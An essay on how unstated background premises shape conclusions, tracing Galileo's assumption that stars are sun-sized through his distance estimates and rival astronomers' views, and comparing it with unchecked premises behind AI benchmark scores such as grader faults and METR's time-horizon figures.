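# Galileo's assumption that the stars are suns, and the unchecked premises behind AI benchmark claims

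## What a background premise does in an inference

A background premise is a statement that a reasoner combines with an observation to reach a conclusion. The conclusion C follows from the observation O and the background premise B together, but from neither alone. Philosophers of science also call such a premise an auxiliary assumption.

Someone walking along a dark country road sees a white light ahead and judges it to be about a kilometre away. The walker observes how bright the light looks, but estimates its distance using the premise that it is a car's headlamp. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a bicycle lamp a hundred times weaker would look just as bright from a hundred metres. If the walker had assumed the light was that bicycle lamp, the same observation would have led to an estimate a tenth as large.

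Galileo calculated the distances of stars from their apparent sizes by assuming that a star is as large as the sun. People often make a similar inference when they take an artificial intelligence (AI) system's score on a set of test tasks and rely on premises about the test to conclude what the system can do.

### Benchmarks, graders and claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials. A grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a program that runs the model's code or compares its answer with a key, a second model that applies written criteria, or a person. In the simplest case, the score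 is the share of answers that pass.

"The model solved 70 of these 100 programming tasks" reports a score, while "The model can do most of a programmer's routine work" is a capability claim, because it covers work the model was not tested on. Evaluators often present scores as if they measured capability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) object in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task consists in, and that evaluators mostly leave this theory implicit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from validity theory, which developed around psychological and educational tests, the rule that a more abstract inference needs stronger conditions, and each added condition gives contrary evidence another way to undermine the inference.

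### Duhem's thesis

The classic account of how such premises work comes from the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who wrote at the turn of the twentieth century. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, considers a physicist who wants to refute a hypothesis H. The physicist derives a prediction P from H, sets up the experiment, and finds that P does not occur. This looks like a proof by contradiction. But H alone does not yield P. The physicist derived P from H joined to a body of other assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, about light, say, and about the instruments. The logic is then:

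(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies P; P is false; so at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Nothing in that result singles out H.

Duhem's example is an experiment Otto Wiener used against Franz Neumann, who held that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. If Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternate dark and light bands. Wiener found no bands and declared Neumann refuted. But his prediction that bands would appear on a photographic plate also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's view is consistent with the experiment if intensity is measured by average potential energy instead. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out from the whole patient which organ is at fault,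 and not to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Scientists face this choice in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from Newton's predictions, and astronomers again postulated an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time the error was in Newton's mechanics, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually accounted for the discrepancy.

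Evaluators of AI systems face the same difficulty. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI system tries to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. The model seemed unable to do more than half of the work. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found that the grader had penalized the answer 96.12 where the key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and acts over many steps). This leaves a small Duhemian puzzle, since the grading, the tasks and the scaffold all changed, and we cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each change contributed.

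Duhem's argument starts from a failed prediction. In Galileo's case, and in most claims based on high scores, nothing has visibly failed. The observation fits the conclusion, but it also fits other conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate problem, called contrastive underdetermination. The best-known example is Nelson Goodman's. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", a word Goodman defined to cover things that are examined before a certain date and green, or first examined later and blue. Both descriptions fit all the evidence so far, but they lead to different predictions about the color of emeralds first examined after that date.

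Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, finds the same pattern in test scores. Suppose a model answers a set of legal questions correctly. Its success fits three descriptions equally well: "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied", and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These descriptions can imply the same result on every scored item but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires current authorities and a live search. Adding more questions produced by the same narrow method may not distinguish between any of the descriptions.

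### Four questions about a premise

A background premise raises at least four separate questions: whether anyone has stated it, whether anyone has tested it, whether it is true, and whether it is decisive or idle. A premise is decisive if replacing it with a suitable rival would change the conclusion, and idle if not. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though critics tend to call assumptions "hidden", "unproven" or "wrong" as if the words meant much the same thing.

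An untested premise may be true, because the lack of a test removes a reason to rely on it but doesn't affect whether it holds. The walker who never checks whether the light is a headlamp may be right about both the headlamp and the kilometre. Adams and Leverrier's calculations relied on an eighth planet that was untested at the time and turned out to exist, while Vulcan, another untested premise, did not.

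A premise can also pass a test and be false. Galileo took the small disks he saw through his telescope for the bodies of the stars, but they came from diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through the telescope's opening. Graney (2009), in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, points out that if the disks are real bodies and all stars are about the same size, the number of stars should grow in a particular way from the brightest to the faintest. Counts of the stars visible to the naked eye agree with this, within the error of Galileo's measurements, but only by coincidence.

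It can be hard to tell whether someone stated a premise, because statements get lost. Galileo stated his in his 1617 notes on the double star Mizar, which *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations* (Graney and Sipes, 2008) reproduces. He wrote that the larger star is 300 times as far away as the sun *if* it is the size of the sun. If someone repeats the 300 without the "if", the next reader can't tell that the result was conditional.

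Something similar has happened to a widely quoted measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) had to explain that this is not how long the model can work on its own. The figure depends on the 50% success rate and on the original tasks, which came mostly from software and research. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which would reduce five hours to between three and eight minutes. METR had published these conditions along with the method, but the claim "AI can now work for five hours" leaves them all out.

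### Finding the decisive premise by replacement

We can test whether a premise is decisive by replacing it with a rival that fits the same observation. If the conclusion changes, the premise was decisive. If the walker assumes the light is a bicycle lamp instead of a car's headlamp, its estimated distance drops from a kilometre to a hundred metres. Assuming it is the left headlamp instead of the right barely changes the estimate, so that choice makes little difference. Whether a premise is decisive also depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the walker only wants to know whether there is a lamp on the road ahead, it doesn't matter whether the lamp belongs to a car or a bicycle.

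Jo and Wilson made such a replacement with real scores. They ran seven openly available language models on eight kinds of task and interpreted the results under several theories of capability. On the simplest theory, capability is the average share of correct answers. On another, drawn from item response theory, it is an underlying trait, and success on hard questions is evidence of more of it. The two theories generally ranked the models alike. But one model that was equally accurate on a word-category exercise and a test of spotting sarcasm was rated less able at sarcasm under the second theory, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The choice of theory therefore made little difference to which model came out best, but it determined whether this model counted as equally able at both tasks.

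METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies the procedure to METR's own estimates. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length to its passes and failures on about 230 tasks. The shape of that curve is a background premise. Other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time, by a factor of about 1.5, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The standard estimate of its 50% horizon was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks, also a defensible choice, reduced that to 7 hours 11 minutes. Estimates from reasonable choices generally stayed inside the confidence interval, which is very wide, and METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any choice of analysis. The conclusion that the horizon is hours rather than minutes therefore doesn't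 depend on the choice of curve, but a claim that it is twelve hours rather than eight does.

A false premise can also make no difference to the conclusion. In *How to do things with theory*, Dethier discusses the pendulum measurements used to test Newton's theory of gravity against Huygens's. The two theories implied different shapes for the earth, and so different variations in gravity with latitude. Observers calculated the acceleration *a* from a pendulum's length *l* and period *T* using the formula *a* = 4π²*l*/*T*². The formula is strictly false because it ignores the width of the swing. For a swing of five degrees to either side, the error in the acceleration is about one part in a thousand, while gravity differs between the equator and the poles by about one part in two hundred. The error is therefore too small to undermine the comparison, and it matters even less if every observer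 uses the same small swing.

Dethier concludes that background assumptions are mostly tools, like a thermometer, rather than premises, and should be judged by whether they are reliable for the job. This counts against the idea that one false assumption ruins an argument. It seems a weaker objection to calling assumptions premises, because the observers needed only the premise that the formula is accurate enough at small swings, not that it is exact, and that weaker premise is true.

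A harder problem for the replacement procedure is deciding which rivals to admit. If any logically possible rival counted, every premise would be decisive, since "grue" fits the emeralds as well as "green" does. W. V. O. Quine thought one could keep almost any belief by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Larry Laudan replied that such radical conclusions depend on confusing weak and strong versions of the claim. In practice, a rival needs some support beyond being consistent with the evidence. The bicycle rival has such support, because bicycles do use country roads at night. A decisive premise is worth testing, but being decisive doesn't make it a bad premise.

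### Independent tests

An independent test of a premise does not presuppose the conclusion that the premise is used to support. The walker can listen for an engine, or wait until the lamp lights up the frame around it. Either would help to tell a car from a bicycle without assuming a distance. Arguing that the light must be a headlamp because nothing weaker would look so bright from a kilometre away would not help, because the walker estimated that distance by assuming the light was a headlamp.

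The same circular reasoning can occur with a benchmark. Suppose someone defends a grader by pointing out that the strongest models score highest, but those models are considered strong because of their scores on that benchmark. The defence then assumes what the grader was supposed to establish. Anthropic recommends a better check, which is to write a reference solution for every task, an answer already known to work, and confirm that the grader accepts it. If the grader rejects it, the fault is in the task or the grader, not the model. This check only detects when a grader wrongly rejects an answer, so a grader that accepts every answer would pass.

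Independent tests also have premises, as Duhem's argument suggests. The walker who listens for an engine assumes that the sound and the light come from the same place, and that the car is not electric. But neither assumption depends on the light's distance, so the walker can be wrong about the distance and still find out what kind of lamp it is.

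## How Galileo calculated the distances of the stars

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the earth travels round the sun once a year. If it does, we see the stars from a slightly different place each month, and over the year a nearby star should appear to shift back and forth against more distant ones. This shift is called annual parallax. Copernicus knew that nobody had seen it, and explained that the stars were too far away for it to show. Astronomers first measured it in the late 1830s, according to ESA's *A history of astrometry*.

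The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had a simpler explanation, that the earth stands still. In his system the sun circles the earth and the planets circle the sun. His system predicts the same apparent motions of the sun, moon and planets as Copernicus's, so observing the planets could not decide between them. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has phases like the moon's. That was strong evidence against Ptolemy's older system, but it fitted Brahe's as well as Copernicus's. Graney (2008) points out in *The Naked Eye Stars as Data Supporting Galileo's Copernican Views* that the stars could in principle settle the matter, because only in Copernicus's system does the earth change its place among them.

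Copernicans had to put the stars very far away to explain why no one had observed their parallax. But a distant body has to be large to cover a noticeable angle in the sky. Brahe and others calculated that if Copernicus was right, a star would have to be bigger than the earth's whole orbit. Galileo published his distances to the stars mainly to answer that objection.

### The distance rule

A body of diameter *D* at distance *L* covers an angle α = *D*/*L*, measured in radians, as long as the angle is small. The same formula holds for the sun, whose distance is one astronomical unit (AU). Dividing one by the other gives the star's distance in AU:

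*L* = (*D* / *D*ₛ) × (αₛ / α)

Here *D*ₛ and αₛ are the sun's real and apparent diameters. Galileo knew αₛ and believed he could measure α with his telescope, but he had no measurement of *D*. He assumed that the star was as large as the sun, which makes the first fraction equal to one and leaves *L* = αₛ/α. The sun covers about half a degree, or 1,800 seconds of arc, so a star 6 seconds wide would be 300 AU away. If he had assumed the star was twice as wide as the sun, he would have calculated 600 AU.

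As far as we know, Galileo first used the rule on Mizar, the middle star in the handle of the Big Dipper. Ondra (1999), in *A New View Of Mizar*, traced the story through Galileo's papers. On 7 January 1617 Benedetto Castelli, a former student, wrote urging him to look at Mizar, which a telescope splits into two stars. Galileo's notes are undated, but he recorded the earth's position in its orbit, which corresponds to 15 January, very probably in 1617. He gave the two stars radii of 3 and 2 arcseconds and the gap between them as 10 arcseconds, so their centres were 15 arcseconds apart. He wrote that the sun's apparent radius was 300 times the larger star's, so the star was 300 times as far away as the sun "if the star is posited to be as big as the Sun".

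The notes give no distance for the smaller star, but by the same rule its apparent diameter of 4 seconds would put it at 450 AU. Christopher Graney, a historian of astronomy, supplies the 450 AU figure in *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax*.

In 1624 Galileo wrote a long reply to Francesco Ingoli, who had argued against Copernicus. In it he used Jupiter to compare the apparent widths of the sun and a star. He wrote that Jupiter is barely 40 arcseconds wide, that the sun is 50 times as wide as Jupiter, and that Jupiter looks at least ten times as wide as an average star. The sun therefore looks 500 times as wide as the star. Assuming that the star is as large as the sun, Galileo concluded that it is 500 AU away. His figures are rounded, since 50 times 40 makes the sun 2,000 arcseconds wide. With the more accurate figure of 1,800, the same star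 would be 450 AU away.

The third calculation is in the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* of 1632, in which the character Salviati argues for Copernicus. Astronomers had long sorted the stars by brightness into magnitudes, from first for the brightest to sixth for the faintest visible to the naked eye. Salviati gives a first-magnitude star a diameter of 5 seconds and a sixth-magnitude star 5/6 of a second. Dividing 1,800 by 5/6 puts the sixth-magnitude star at 2,160 AU. He does not work out the distance of the first-magnitude star, which would be 360 AU.

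### Same kind, same size, same brightness

Galileo called the stars "so many suns". This could mean that they are the same kind of body as the sun, that they are the same size, or that they give off as much light. The distance rule requires only that they be the same size.

Galileo's arguments mostly concerned what kind of thing the stars are, rather than their size. He told Ingoli that stars shine by their own light, so they lack nothing that would entitle them to be called suns. That makes a sun-sized star easier to believe in, but Galileo knew that things of one kind can differ enormously in size. When he defended the vastness of Copernicus's universe in the *Dialogue*, he pointed out that an elephant is immense compared with an ant, though both are land animals. He also told Ingoli that it was not hard to believe some stars were larger than the sun.

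The rule doesn't use the amount of light a star gives off. Graney imagines two stars the size of the sun, at the same distance, one of which gives off less light. Galileo would have expected to see two equally wide disks, one dimmer than the other, and would have calculated the same distance for both. The walker on the country road, by contrast, judged a lamp's distance from its brightness.

The rule's second premise is that the disk seen through the telescope is the body of the star. In the *Starry Messenger* of 1610, Galileo wrote that the stars never show a circular edge and look like blazes with rays vibrating around them, but by 1617 he was measuring their radii. He came to think that glare makes a star look a hundred or more times too large to the naked eye, and that a good telescope removes the glare.

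Galileo had tested this, too. He hung a cord in the direction of the star Vega and moved back and forth until it just hid the star, then calculated the star's apparent diameter from the cord's width and its distance from his eye. He held that this method could show, without a telescope, that a first-magnitude star is 5 arcseconds across. He also watched Sirius from darkness until sunrise. To the naked eye it shrank and vanished as the sky grew light, but through the telescope it looked the same throughout.

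These tests were sensible, and they supported his view that most of a star's apparent width is glare, but they could not show that the remaining disk was the star itself. A disk produced by the telescope could also have looked the same at midnight and at dawn, and the disks did come from diffraction. If the star is narrower than its disk, a sun-sized star must be farther away than the rule gives, and Galileo's 300 AU becomes a minimum.

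### Where Galileo put the "if"

In 1617, Galileo stated the condition that the stars are as large as the sun. He did so again in the *Dialogue*, where Salviati's calculation holds if a sixth-magnitude star "is really equal to the sun and not larger". In the letter to Ingoli, however, he wrote that from the ratio of 500 between the apparent diameters "it immediately follows" that the stars are 500 times as far away as the sun. This follows only if the stars are as large as the sun.

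Galileo's sentence looks worse out of context. Graney's 2008 article quotes it alone, but *Visible Stars as Apparent Observational Evidence in Favor of the Copernican Principle* (Graney, 2009) prints the longer passage. A few lines earlier, Galileo had proposed "taking an average fixed star to be as large as the sun", and a few lines later he repeated that the objections disappear if we take stars of the third magnitude to equal the sun. The complete letter, available in Portuguese as Galilei (2005), also has an earlier calculation that he introduces with "supposing". So "immediately" was careless, but he had not hidden or forgotten the premise.

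If anything, Galileo drops the condition faster in the *Dialogue*. Two sentences after the "if", Salviati uses the result as an established figure: "the distance of the fixed star is, as we said, 2,160 radii". Galileo did not put an "if" before the premise about the disk in any of these calculations. He treated the star's diameter as something he had observed.

### Did he need the stars to be as large as the sun?

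Galileo may not have needed his premise about the stars' size to be true. He uses the calculation in the *Dialogue* to answer an objection that Simplicio, a defender of Aristotle, reads from a booklet. The objection is that if the earth's orbit is imperceptibly small compared with the sphere of the stars, even the smallest stars must be larger than that orbit. Salviati replies that the objectors have greatly overestimated the stars' apparent diameters. He later concludes that, to explain a star's apparent size, "it is not necessary to assume it to be larger than the sun".

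Salviati is making a claim about what is possible. The objectors say that Copernicus's system requires enormous stars, so a single consistent arrangement without such stars is enough to prove them wrong. Salviati can therefore assume that the stars are suns for the sake of argument, without believing it, and it does no harm that nobody has tested the assumption.

But the arrangement has to be consistent, so the parallax of a star 2,160 AU away must be small enough to have escaped notice. Salviati compares it with the shift in the sun's position caused by the earth's radius. On his figures, the star would move by about 191 seconds of arc between opposite sides of the earth's orbit, and the earth's radius would shift the sun by about 171, so both are roughly three minutes. He later argues that even an instrument with an arm three or four yards long may be wrong by two or three minutes, so the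 defence just about works for a faint star observed without a telescope.

Galileo's distances for the bright stars are too small to explain why no parallax was seen. A first-magnitude star at 360 AU would appear to move by 19 arcminutes in half a year, which is more than half the apparent width of the sun and many times the error that Salviati allows the instruments. Galileo could not move the stars farther away without making them larger than the sun. Ingoli, who relied on Brahe, thought the stars had to be 14,000 AU away for the parallax to disappear. Galileo's reply to him implies that an average star is as large as the sun if it is 500 AU away. To show the same disk from 14,000 AU, it would have to be 28 times as wide as the sun, though still much smaller than the stars that Brahe thought Copernicus needed.

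The charitable reading fits the reply to Simplicio, but only for the faintest stars. It doesn't fit the notes of 1617, where Galileo had no opponent to answer and was apparently trying to find out how far away Mizar was. In the *Dialogue*, Salviati also gives it as his own opinion that the stars are suns and that some are two or three times as far away as others.

### What Mizar should have done

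If both stars of Mizar are as large as the sun, one is 150 AU farther away than the other, and they only happen to lie in nearly the same direction. The nearer star should then show more parallax. When the earth moves sideways by the radius of its orbit, a star at 300 AU shifts by 688 arcseconds and a star at 450 AU by 458. *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations* calculates the difference as 230 arcseconds. Galileo had measured the two stars as 15 arcseconds apart.

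Half a year later, when the earth is on the opposite side of its orbit, the difference would be just as large in the other direction. Averaged over the year, the change is 3 to 4 arcseconds a day. In a week, one star should have shifted relative to the other by more than the apparent distance between them.

Graney estimates that Galileo could measure to about 2 seconds. Galileo recorded Jupiter's diameter shrinking from 41.5 to 39.25 seconds, which agrees with modern calculations, and he measured the separation of Mizar's two stars as 15 seconds, for which the modern figure is 14.4. Harald Siebert, a historian who has also studied these observations, assumes that the close agreement for Mizar is an accident. The prediction hardly depends on who is right, because the rule puts one star 50% farther away than the other. Graney calculates that a difference of 2.2% would have been enough for Galileo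 to detect the parallax, even if he could only notice a change of 15 seconds.

The stars of Mizar show no such movement. They are at the same distance from us, and Ondra reports that they probably take a few thousand years to orbit each other.

Duhem's problem arises here again. Galileo had assumed that the earth moves, that the disks are the bodies of the stars, and that both stars are as large as the sun. Some of his contemporaries would have given up the first assumption. *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations* examines two ways of keeping it. One is to place both stars a hundred times as far away as he thought. The difference in parallax would fall to about 2 seconds, which he could have missed, but each star would have to be a hundred times as wide as the sun.

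Alternatively, the two stars may differ in size. If the larger one is as wide as the sun and the smaller is two-thirds as wide, both can be about 300 AU away, at distances that differ by less than 1 AU. Both stars are still more or less sunlike, and this is closer to the truth. But Galileo's method then fails, because a small disk may belong either to a distant star or to a small one. He had also drawn the Trapezium, a tight group of stars in Orion, and noted that the disks in that region differed in width by a factor of four or five. If those stars are also neighbours, their real sizes differ by that much. In the *Dialogue*, the disks of the brightest and faintest naked-eye stars differ only by a factor of six, so variation in real size could account for most of what Galileo took for differences in distance.

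### Did he look again?

Ondra writes that the first observers of double stars detected no credible relative motion. Very little evidence survives of what they were looking for. Galileo's replies to Castelli are lost, and Castelli never openly stated the purpose of their search. Graney knows of no note by Galileo recording that he observed Mizar or the Trapezium again to check for parallax.

Galileo may have had parallax in mind. In 1611 Lodovico Ramponi had written to him describing how a close pair of stars could reveal the earth's motion. Castelli reported in November 1616 that a faint star near Mizar had moved slightly since the summer, so he at least was watching for such changes. Two months later he wrote that one could hardly wish for anything better than Mizar "in our pursuit." Galileo's sheet also begins with the earth's position and its angle from the star. It is hard to see why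 he would have wanted these unless he meant to compare the observation with one from another time of year.

Yet in the *Dialogue* he presented the test as something for the future. Salviati suggests that if a telescope found a tiny star close to a large one, observers might see the two shift. He does not mention that Galileo had found such a pair fifteen years earlier. Salviati also remarks that anyone who had tried a different way to look for parallax, sighting a star against a beam on a mountain top, would surely have reported the result, whichever side it favoured.

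Graney takes this silence as concealment. In *Letter to the Editor of Sky & Telescope* (2006), he wrote that Galileo was apparently "sitting on results that strongly challenged the Copernican theory". The magazine printed a phrase about "ethical points" that Graney had not written, and he had it corrected. In a 2024 article for the Vatican Observatory, he is blunter, calling the passage in the *Dialogue* "bogus information" and saying that such conduct would upend a scientist's career today.

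This is one historian's reading, and it requires that Galileo looked again, saw no change and understood what that meant. Graney writes in *Galileo's Double Star* that Galileo must have been very disappointed by his later observations, but he is inferring both the observations and the disappointment. The inference has some basis, since Galileo thought he had measured Mizar's distance and knew of Ramponi's test, which gave him good reason to look again. However, his notes contain no calculation of the expected shift, and he may never have made one.

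Siebert describes the search for parallax as a "win-win situation" for Copernicans, because finding it would give them their proof, and they could explain a failure to find it by saying that the stars were too far away. On that view, Galileo might have thought that a failure to see movement in Mizar was not worth reporting. Graney answers that an astronomer who claims to know that a star is 300 AU away can't also say that it is too far away to show parallax, which seems logically right to me. No known document shows whether Galileo saw the conflict.

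### A test the premises would have passed

Mizar counts against Galileo's premises, but another test would have seemed to confirm them. Graney carries out that test with modern data in two articles on the naked-eye stars. There is no sign that Galileo did anything like it.

If the stars are all as large as the sun and scattered evenly through space, the number within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance. By Galileo's rule, a star's distance is inversely proportional to the width of its disk, so the number of stars with disks at least α wide is proportional to 1/α³. The widths in the *Dialogue*, 5 seconds for the first magnitude and 5/6 for the sixth, fit a straight line, α = (5/6)(7 − *M*), where *M* is the magnitude. The number of stars of magnitude *M* or brighter should therefore be proportional to 1/(7 − *M*)³.

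Graney takes the total from the *Bright Star Catalog*, a modern list of 8,404 stars down to the sixth magnitude. The formula then predicts about 130 stars of the third magnitude or brighter and about 1,050 of the fifth or brighter. He finds the curve consistent with the catalog's counts once he allows for Galileo's measurement errors. The allowance is generous, since an error of 2 seconds is more than twice the width of a sixth-magnitude disk. Still, if the stars were fixed to a single sphere around the earth, there would be no reason for faint stars to outnumber bright ones in anything like this pattern, and a Copernican could have made much use of that in argument.

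The counts would not have tested whether the stars are as large as the sun, which is the premise that matters most for the distances. Graney has to choose the density of stars in space to make the total 8,404. If every star were a hundred times as wide as the sun, every distance would be a hundred times greater and the density a million times lower, but the predicted counts would be the same. The prediction requires the stars to be equal to one another, whatever their size. The counts would not have proved that the earth goes round the sun either. Graney notes that a stubborn opponent could still have claimed that all the scattered stars turned about a motionless earth.

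Even the agreement on equal sizes is a coincidence. Every star forms the same pattern of light in a given telescope, bright in the middle and fading outwards. The eye sees only the part above a certain brightness, and that part reaches farther from the centre for a bright star. In Graney's example, a first-magnitude star appears to fill 93% of the pattern's central radius and a fifth-magnitude star 65%. Galileo was therefore indirectly measuring how bright a star looked when he thought he was measuring its width.

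When stars are scattered through space, fainter ones are more numerous, whatever their real sizes. Fainter stars also had narrower disks in Galileo's telescope, and his rule converts narrower disks into larger distances, so his formula was bound to give more stars at larger distances. The count rises at roughly the right rate, but that depends on the width of his telescope and the sensitivity of his eye. With a larger telescope on a clear night, the link between a star's brightness and the width of its disk would have been less obvious.

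## What other astronomers concluded from the same kind of evidence

Galileo's rule gives a star's distance from its apparent width and an assumed real size. An astronomer who thought he knew the distance could turn the rule round and calculate the real size:

*D* / *D*ₛ = *L* × (α / αₛ)

Here *L* is the distance in AU, and the other symbols are defined as before. Tycho Brahe, Simon Marius and Johannes Kepler all agreed with Galileo that stars have a measurable apparent width, but they combined that width with other premises and so reached pictures of the universe different from his.

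### Brahe's objection

Working before the telescope, Brahe gave a typical first-magnitude star an apparent diameter of 120 seconds of arc, about a fifteenth of the moon's, and a sixth-magnitude star 20 seconds. In *Regarding How Tycho Brahe Noted the Absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, Graney (2011) uses these figures to calculate how large the stars would be in each system.

In Brahe's own system, the stars lie just beyond Saturn, about 12.5 AU away. He took the sun's apparent width to be 31 arcminutes and a first-magnitude star's to be 2, so the star is 12.5 × 2/31, or about 0.8, times as wide as the sun. Even the faintest stars are larger than the moon.

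In Copernicus's system, the stars must be so far away that Brahe's instruments, which could measure a star's position to about one minute of arc, could not detect their parallax. The earth's orbit is 2 AU across, which spans one minute of arc at a distance of about 6,875 AU. A first-magnitude star appears 2 minutes wide and the sun 31, so if the star is that far away, it is 6,875 × 2/31, or about 440, times as wide as the sun. A sixth-magnitude star at the same distance is 74 times as wide as the sun.

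Brahe made the point more simply in a November 1589 letter to Christoph Rothmann, a Copernican and court astronomer at Kassel. Graney (2023) prints the passage in *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?*. Brahe gives a third-magnitude star an apparent width of one arcminute. If the earth's orbit also spans no more than one arcminute when seen from the star, the star must be at least as wide as the orbit. If astronomers still found no parallax with better instruments, the star would have to be even wider.

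The geometry is sound, but it doesn't show that such stars are absurd. Rothmann asked what was absurd about a star as large as the earth's orbit, and argued that a greater king deserves a larger palace. Brahe answered that nature keeps its parts in proportion, as in the human bodies drawn by Albrecht Dürer. Brahe's argument therefore depended on the assumption that stars are comparable in size to the sun and planets.

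That is close to Galileo's premise. If Brahe had assumed that a first-magnitude star was exactly as large as the sun, his measurement of its disk would have put it 15.5 AU away, not far beyond where he actually placed it. Galileo measured a disk 24 times narrower for such a star, so he calculated a much larger distance.

Brahe's comparison is also less balanced than it looks, because he had no measurement of the stars' distance in his own system. Graney notes that 11 AU would have served as well as 12.5. The stars came out a reasonable size partly because Brahe chose a convenient distance for them.

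The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens later called the size of the stars Brahe's "principal argument" against Copernicus. But Blair (1990), in *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System*, finds that Brahe objected mainly to the earth's motion. In 1574, fifteen years before the letter to Rothmann, he was already saying that this motion violated physical principles. He also appealed to scripture. The size of the stars probably strengthened a view he already held.

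Graney thinks Brahe took the idea from old discussions of why Genesis calls the moon a "great light" when astronomers thought the stars were larger, though the evidence is circumstantial. One of those texts also contains Galileo's premise, about twelve centuries before he used it. Augustine, who died in 430, mentions people who "boldly assert" that many stars equal or exceed the sun and look small only because they are farther away.

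### What Marius saw

Simon Marius, an astronomer at Ansbach in Germany, reports in the preface to *Mundus Iovialis* ("The World of Jupiter", 1614) that his telescope shows all the more conspicuous stars as round, especially those in the Great Dog and the Little Dog and the brighter ones in Orion, Leo and the Great Bear. He is surprised that Galileo had not seen this. *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho* (Graney, 2015) translates the passage.

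Galileo's early statement that stars show no circular edge had become an argument for Copernicus, because immense distance would explain why nobody could make out their globes. Marius replied that the globes were now visible. He concluded that this refuted the argument and established that the stars were not at "such an incredible distance" as Copernicus required.

If the disks are the bodies of the stars, Marius was right to reject the Copernicans' argument. But it doesn't follow that the stars are near, since an enormous star far away would show the same disk. Marius needed a premise to rule out enormous stars, but he didn't state one. He also didn't give the width of a disk, a distance, or a limit on parallax. He wrote that the matter would have to be discussed elsewhere.

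Graney supplies the missing step from Brahe: stars that show disks must be either fairly near or huge, and Marius would not accept that they were huge. In *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, Graney had gone further, suggesting that Marius worked out from his observations at least some of the consequences that Graney himself draws from star counts and double stars. He presents this as conjecture, based largely on how carefully Marius studied Jupiter's moons. The explanation based on Brahe is simpler and seems more likely, since Marius refers to Brahe's system in the passage and does not mention double stars.

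Marius and Galileo are the closest comparison among these astronomers, because both used small telescopes and saw the same kind of disk. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (2010) points out that both took the disks for the stars' physical bodies, yet Marius used them to argue for Brahe's system and Galileo used them to argue for Copernicus's. They also agreed that the stars shine by their own light. Galileo's estimates of the stars' distances fit Brahe's system better than Copernicus's, because they were too small to explain why no parallax had been seen if the Earth moved.

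### Kepler's giant stars

Kepler believed that the earth moved and accepted that the stars were as wide as they looked, so he concluded that they were enormous. He explained this in *De Stella Nova* (1606), a book about the new star that had appeared in 1604. *Of Mites and Men* (Graney 2018) translates the chapter on size.

Kepler derived the stars' distance from an assumed proportion, not a measurement. He thought the universe would be well proportioned if the ratio of the sun's radius to the radius of Saturn's orbit equaled the ratio of that orbit's radius to the distance of the stars. He took the sun's radius as 6 earth radii and that of Saturn's orbit as 14,320, which put the stars 14,320²/6, or about 34 million, earth radii away (roughly 24,000 AU). He calculated that the resulting parallax would be about a seventh of an arcminute, which no astronomer of the time could detect.

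From that distance, Saturn's orbit would look about 3 minutes of arc wide. Kepler estimated that Sirius looked 4 minutes wide, so it had to be larger than the planetary system. A star that looked only 18 seconds wide, slightly less than Brahe's figure for the faintest stars, would be as wide as the earth's orbit.

Brahe had complained that such a universe was like a body with a nose many times larger than the rest of it. Kepler replied that nature contains both mites and a 120-foot snake described by Pliny, which Kepler reckoned was 100,000 times as long as a mite. He also thought the speeds in a geocentric universe were harder to believe than the sizes in Copernicus's. Saturn moves about 300 German miles an hour if Copernicus is right, but over two million if the heavens turn round the earth every day. Kepler and Brahe disagreed about which disproportion was more tolerable, and measuring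 a star's width could not settle that.

### The brightness argument

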